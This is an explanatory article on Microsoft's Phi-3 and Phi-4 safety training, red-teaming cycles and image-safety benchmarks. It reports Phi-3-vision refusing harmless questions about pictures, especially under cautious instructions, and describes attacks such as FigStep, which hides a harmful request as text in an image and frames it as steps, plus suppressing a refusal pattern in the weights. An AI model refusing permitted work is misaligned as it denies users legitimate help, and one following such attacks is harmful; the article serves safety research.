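According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report*, Phi-3-small, Phi-3-medium and Phi-3.5-MoE went through the same red-teaming process with identical datasets and slightly more samples. This suggests that repeating the cycle may matter more for finding faults than for training them away, since a later model can be trained from the start on everything the earlier rounds found. Each new model still needs its own tests, because models trained on the same datasets can behave differently. Phi-3-small refused more than twice as many safe prompts as Phi-3-medium.

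There are good reasons to test a model again after changing it, though they don't show how much each extra round achieves. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a fix can introduce new risks, which testers can only find by looking again. Haider and colleagues add that benchmarks can't capture every risk. Human testers can look for new kinds of harm, use the latest methods of attack and judge ambiguous answers, including whether a user is likely to trust bad advice.

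*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed red-teaming across the industry. It judged the practice useful but warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Microsoft told developers that the Phi-3 models could still produce harmful content, rather than presenting red-teaming as a complete fix. It advised them to test the models for their own uses and add safeguards such as input and output filters.

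### Later use and automation

Microsoft continued to use the method. In 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommended break-fix cycles and gave Phi-3 as an example. They argued that no amount of training can guarantee safety, so the aim should be to make attacks cost more than they are worth.

Microsoft's red team spent two weeks testing Phi-4, a text model released in December 2024. The team found several risky behaviours, which Microsoft addressed with further rounds of safety training, according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). Phi-4's defect rate for protected content was 12.1 percent, about half of Phi-3-medium's, and its jailbreak rate was 7.3 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for Phi-3-medium. But its rate for continuing harmful text was higher, at 3.6 percent compared with 1.0 percent. These comparisons are approximate, because Microsoft reused the old Phi-3 figures, which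 came from tests with GPT-4 as the simulated user, while the Phi-4 tests used GPT-4o.

The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety approach "almost identical" to Phi-3's, again with a red team testing the model repeatedly during training. The main change was to translate the safety data into other languages. When Microsoft added known jailbreaks to simulated conversations, Phi-4-Mini gave harmful answers 1.25 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for Phi-3.5-mini. Over-refusal hardly changed, with Phi-4-Mini refusing 52 safe prompts on XSTest and Phi-3.5-mini refusing 53. Phi-4-Mini also refused 187 unsafe prompts, compared with 174 for Phi-3.5-mini.

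It is less clear whether Microsoft used the cycle for its 2026 vision model, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B. Aneja and colleagues describe using safety data in one phase of training and automated red teaming afterwards, but they don't mention repeated rounds.

Other researchers have automated a similar loop. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system from Anthropic's fellowship programme that repairs one known fault at a time. The system starts from a single example, such as a model agreeing with a user's factual mistake, and generates many related kinds of harmful and harmless prompts. It then retrains the model repeatedly, adjusting the mix of data based on earlier results. The researchers aimed for a failure rate below 5 percent and a loss of at most 1 percent on tests of general ability, with as few mistaken refusals as possible.

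They also included checks that the Phi-3 paper lacks. A3 keeps some kinds of prompt out of training and uses them only for testing. On these prompts, after training, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 agreed with users' mistakes 5.3 percent of the time and objected mistakenly 1.1 percent of the time.

For one type of jailbreak, Zhang and colleagues compared A3 with a method that generated all its training prompts at once, without adapting them. With that method, the failure rate was 12.7 percent on the kinds of prompt kept for testing, well above the goal. This is some evidence that adapting over several rounds helps, although the two methods also differed in how they mixed the training data.

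A3 was much less effective on Llama 3.1 8B, where it cut the failure rate by just over two percentage points. That model easily lost other abilities during retraining, so A3 devoted 85 percent of the training to ordinary examples. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing safety data into a model's general post-training instead, as Microsoft did with Phi-3. A3 also needs an example of the fault to start from, which a red team or an automated audit still has to find.

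## How safe was the vision model itself?

Safety training raised Phi-3-vision's scores on all three image-safety benchmarks Microsoft used, and the model scored slightly higher than GPT-4V on one of them. In independent tests, Phi-3-vision refused to describe most bloody or pornographic pictures, but it usually complied when a harmful request was written inside a picture.

### What images add to the problem

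A request to a vision-language model can be harmful because of its text, its picture, or only the combination of the two. Someone who wants instructions for a crime can type the request, or photograph a handwritten note and ask the model to follow it. The combination is harmful when someone sends a photo of sleeping tablets and asks, "How many of these can I give my toddler?" The same question would be harmless with a photo of strawberries, so the model may answer unsafely if it fails to recognise the tablets.

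A weak model can also avoid harm by accident. *MSTS* (2025), a test with 400 English image-and-text prompts, found that commercial models gave unsafe answers less than 0.5 percent of the time. Some open models were clearly less safe, and many of their harmless answers came from misunderstanding the prompt. These models might therefore become more dangerous as their vision improved. *EviSafe* (2026) tests whether a model has noticed a risk by removing or replacing the dangerous detail in a scene and seeing whether the answer changes. It found that safe answers were often a poor guide to whether the model had noticed the risk.

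A model that does well on text safety tests may do worse when prompts include images. For Microsoft's later Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, Aneja and colleagues report a defect rate of 1.4 percent on text prompts and 4.5 percent on prompts with images.

### What Microsoft documented

Microsoft took the safety examples for Phi-3-vision's SFT and DPO from its text-only data and from new image-and-text datasets it made in-house, according to the *Phi-3 Technical Report*. The new datasets covered harm categories that Microsoft had identified in public and internal safety benchmarks. The company then tested the model on three benchmarks, and its internal red team evaluated it.

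Microsoft doesn't say how many rounds of training and testing the vision models went through, what the red team found when it used images, or whether those findings led to new training data. It says that other Phi-3 models went through the same red-teaming process as Phi-3-mini, but doesn't include the vision models in that statement. Because the red team was involved, at least part of the break-fix cycle took place, and a full cycle is plausible but undocumented.

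The model cards don't settle the question. The Phi-3.5-vision card describes a safety approach shared by the whole Phi-3 family and lists red teaming, simulated hostile conversations and benchmarks among the tests. It refers readers to the technical report for details and doesn't mention *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, the break-fix paper. The Phi-3-vision card has no section on safety evaluation. In 2025, Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* cited the break-fix paper for text safety but not in its explanation of vision safety.

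### Scores with and without safety training

Outsiders can't inspect the questions in Microsoft's internal benchmark. RTVLM is a public red-teaming benchmark that also covers privacy, fairness and whether answers are faithful to the picture. VLGuard, also public, has 3,000 images with safe and harmful requests. *Tit-for-Tat* (2025) notes that its harmful material appears in both the pictures and the text.

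All three scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is safer. The first column shows a version of Phi-3-vision without safety training.

| Benchmark | No safety training | Phi-3-vision | Phi-3.5-vision | Phi-4-multimodal | Qwen-VL-Chat | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 7.06 | 8.30 | 8.16 | 7.96 | 7.27 | 8.55 |
| RTVLM | 3.56 | 4.64 | 5.44 | 6.39 | 4.78 | 6.81 |
| VLGuard | 4.66 | 9.12 | 9.10 | 8.91 | 8.33 | 8.90 |

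Safety training raised Phi-3-vision's score by 1.24 points on the internal benchmark, 1.08 on RTVLM and 4.46 on VLGuard. Scores on the internal benchmark and VLGuard rose in nearly every category of harm. But on RTVLM, Phi-3-vision still scored more than two points below GPT-4V and slightly below Qwen-VL-Chat.

In the August 2024 version of the technical report, Microsoft makes the same comparison for Phi-3.5-vision and reports gains of 1.10, 1.88 and 4.44 points. But the scores without safety training are identical to those in the May version, to two decimal places on all three benchmarks. Two separately trained models would be very unlikely to match so exactly, so Microsoft probably reused the old scores. If so, the August gains also reflect everything else that changed between the two models, and the May figures are better evidence of the effect of safety training.

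Microsoft also doesn't explain how it turned answers into scores. A 9.1 could mean that 91 percent of answers were completely safe and the rest completely unsafe, or that nearly every answer had a minor fault. The two cases would pose very different risks for a developer. For Phi-4-multimodal, Microsoft describes a separate test in which a specially trained version of GPT-4o graded answers to harmful image-and-text prompts by severity, but it doesn't say whether the same grader produced the benchmark scores.

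Nor does Microsoft report how often the vision models refused harmless requests about images, so over-refusal could account for part of their high scores.

### Why VLGuard rose most

Phi-3-vision improved far more on VLGuard than on RTVLM, probably more because of what the benchmarks test than because of where its scores started. Its low starting score on VLGuard left plenty of room to improve, but it started even lower on RTVLM. SFT and DPO can use examples to directly teach a model to refuse plainly harmful requests. RTVLM's questions about faithfulness also require the model to interpret images accurately, which examples of refusals don't teach.

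Microsoft's choice of training data may have helped too. It built the data around harm categories from existing benchmarks, so the model was trained on the kinds of harm that the tests would cover. This makes the scores weaker evidence about harms that the benchmarks leave out. Microsoft doesn't say whether it trained Phi-3-vision on any of VLGuard's own examples. Aneja and colleagues report that it did so for Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, so a high VLGuard score for that model would be less informative.

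Microsoft reports no test like the one in A3 that checks its vision models on kinds of prompts kept out of training. Independent benchmarks partly make up for this, because Microsoft is less likely to have designed its training data around them.

### Failures that Microsoft admits

Phi-3-vision sometimes answered harmful or sensitive requests even after safety training. Microsoft's examples are solving some kinds of captcha, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs, and describing scam images that contain false information.

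The researchers think these failures come partly from useful skills, such as reading text, that the model learned in ordinary training. They call this a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The explanation fits captchas well, since reading distorted letters takes much the same skill as reading a crumpled receipt. Weakening that skill would also make the model worse at reading receipts, so safety training has to teach it to recognise captchas and decline to solve them. Scam images are less clear-cut, because an accurate description could help someone spot a fraud. Harm is more likely if the model repeats the scam's claims as if they were true.

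Microsoft also found that Phi-3-vision sometimes made unsupported claims, and said this could make the model unreliable in sensitive areas such as finance. The company planned to add more DPO examples to address this.

In both model cards, Microsoft warns that models with vision may be able to identify people in pictures. It says safety training steers the models to refuse requests to do this, but gives no figure for how often they refuse. It suggests that developers consider further protection, such as blurring faces before a picture reaches the model.

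### An independent test of harmful images and hidden requests

*REVAL* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest independent test. It compared 26 vision-language models on about 144,000 image-and-text questions. Phi-3-vision came fourth overall, behind GPT-4o, GLM-4V-9B (an open model) and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its safety results varied widely. The figures below are percentages.

| Test | Phi-3-vision | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
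|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to describe bloody images | 75.6 | 5.3 | 37.6 |
| Refused to describe pornographic images | 94.9 | 92.9 | 64.2 |
| Refused to describe images of protests | 31.5 | 31.6 | 17.1 |
| Refused to reveal private or sensitive details | 61.1 | 61.8 | 30.5 |
| Complied with harmful requests: MM-SafetyBench | 22.5 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Complied with harmful requests: FigStep | 86.0 | 44.0 | 56.6 |

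Phi-3-vision refused bloody and pornographic images more often than any other model in the test. Zhang and colleagues count these refusals as good safety awareness, but whether a refusal is good depends on the user. A content moderator may need a description of a bloody photograph, and someone reading the news may want a description of a protest photograph. GPT-4o's low refusal rate for bloody images may be deliberate rather than a failure.

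The last two rows are easier to interpret because the requests themselves are harmful. MM-SafetyBench pairs a question with a picture that contains harmful words, a generated illustration of the subject, or both. Phi-3-vision had the second-lowest failure rate of the 26 models. This is good evidence that its safety training worked beyond Microsoft's three benchmarks, although some of its safe answers may have been accidental in the way *MSTS* describes.

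The FigStep attack uses an image that is blank except for a harmful instruction, and leads the model through the task step by step. Phi-3-vision complied with 430 of the 500 requests (86 percent). Most open-weight models did about as badly or worse, but GLM-4V-9B, also open-weight, complied with only 55 percent.

Zhang and colleagues point to FigStep's step-by-step reasoning to explain Phi-3-vision's failures on that test. MM-SafetyBench also puts harmful words in its images but makes its requests more directly, so reading text in pictures can't be the whole explanation. Phi-3-vision's safety training may have taught it to refuse direct requests but not to recognise the same requests when they are framed as tasks to complete. That would also explain how the model could score above 9 on VLGuard and still fail FigStep most of the time.

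The weakness extended beyond borderline subjects. When Zhang and colleagues combined the two tests, Phi-3-vision complied with 55 percent of requests involving fraud and 49 percent of those involving hate speech, compared with 10 and 11 percent for GPT-4o.

Phi-3-vision refused to reveal private details such as phone numbers or addresses about as often as GPT-4o. But it was poor at judging what was private. It was right about 59 percent of pictures and 49 percent of questions, where guessing would score 50 percent. Its refusals may therefore depend more on familiar wording than on an understanding of what needs protecting.

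In tests of bias, Phi-3-vision was among the most accurate models on questions with fixed answers. But when the models wrote freely about pictures of people from different religions, Phi-3-vision had the largest gap in average tone between groups, at 0.86, compared with 0.60 for the next worst model.

### Refusing harmless questions about pictures

*When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) examines what happens when a model is told to be cautious. The researchers gave Phi-3-vision and two other open models 2,000 harmless questions from each of three image benchmarks. They asked each question once normally and once with an instruction to decline if the answer was uncertain, unsupported or not clearly visible.

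| Questions declined by Phi-3-vision | Normal instruction | Cautious instruction |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 (everyday photographs) | 7% | 44% |
| GQA (objects and how they relate) | 4% | 40% |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 6% | 36% |

These figures appear in the paper as 0.07, 0.44 and so on under a percent sign, but they must be fractions, because 0.07 percent of 2,000 questions would be 1.4 questions.

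Phi-3-vision was the only one of the three models to decline any questions under the normal instruction. This fits its high refusal rate in Vision Arena and suggests that its training left it somewhat overcautious about ordinary pictures. The cautious instruction made the overcaution much worse, which matters because developers often add such instructions to prevent invented answers. Some of the refusals did prevent wrong answers, though.

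Gupta and Chakraborty also tested whether the models had stopped using the picture when they declined. They replaced each image with a corrupted copy and measured the change in the model's score for the first token of its original answer:

$$V_l = z_l^{\text{clean}} - z_l^{\text{corrupt}}$$

Here z is the token's score at layer l (one of the model's successive processing steps), computed with either the clean or the corrupted image. A V near zero would mean the picture had little influence. The picture still had influence when the models refused, so losing access to it does not explain the refusals.

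To find a pattern of internal activity associated with declining, the researchers then subtracted each model's average activity on questions it answered from its average on questions it declined. Activity for the two groups of questions overlapped heavily in Phi-3-vision but was clearly separate in Qwen3-VL. Suppressing the pattern still made all three models answer more often, without retraining. Anyone with a copy of the weights can make this kind of change. Gupta and Chakraborty used it to recover answers to harmless questions and did not test whether it would also weaken refusals of harmful ones.
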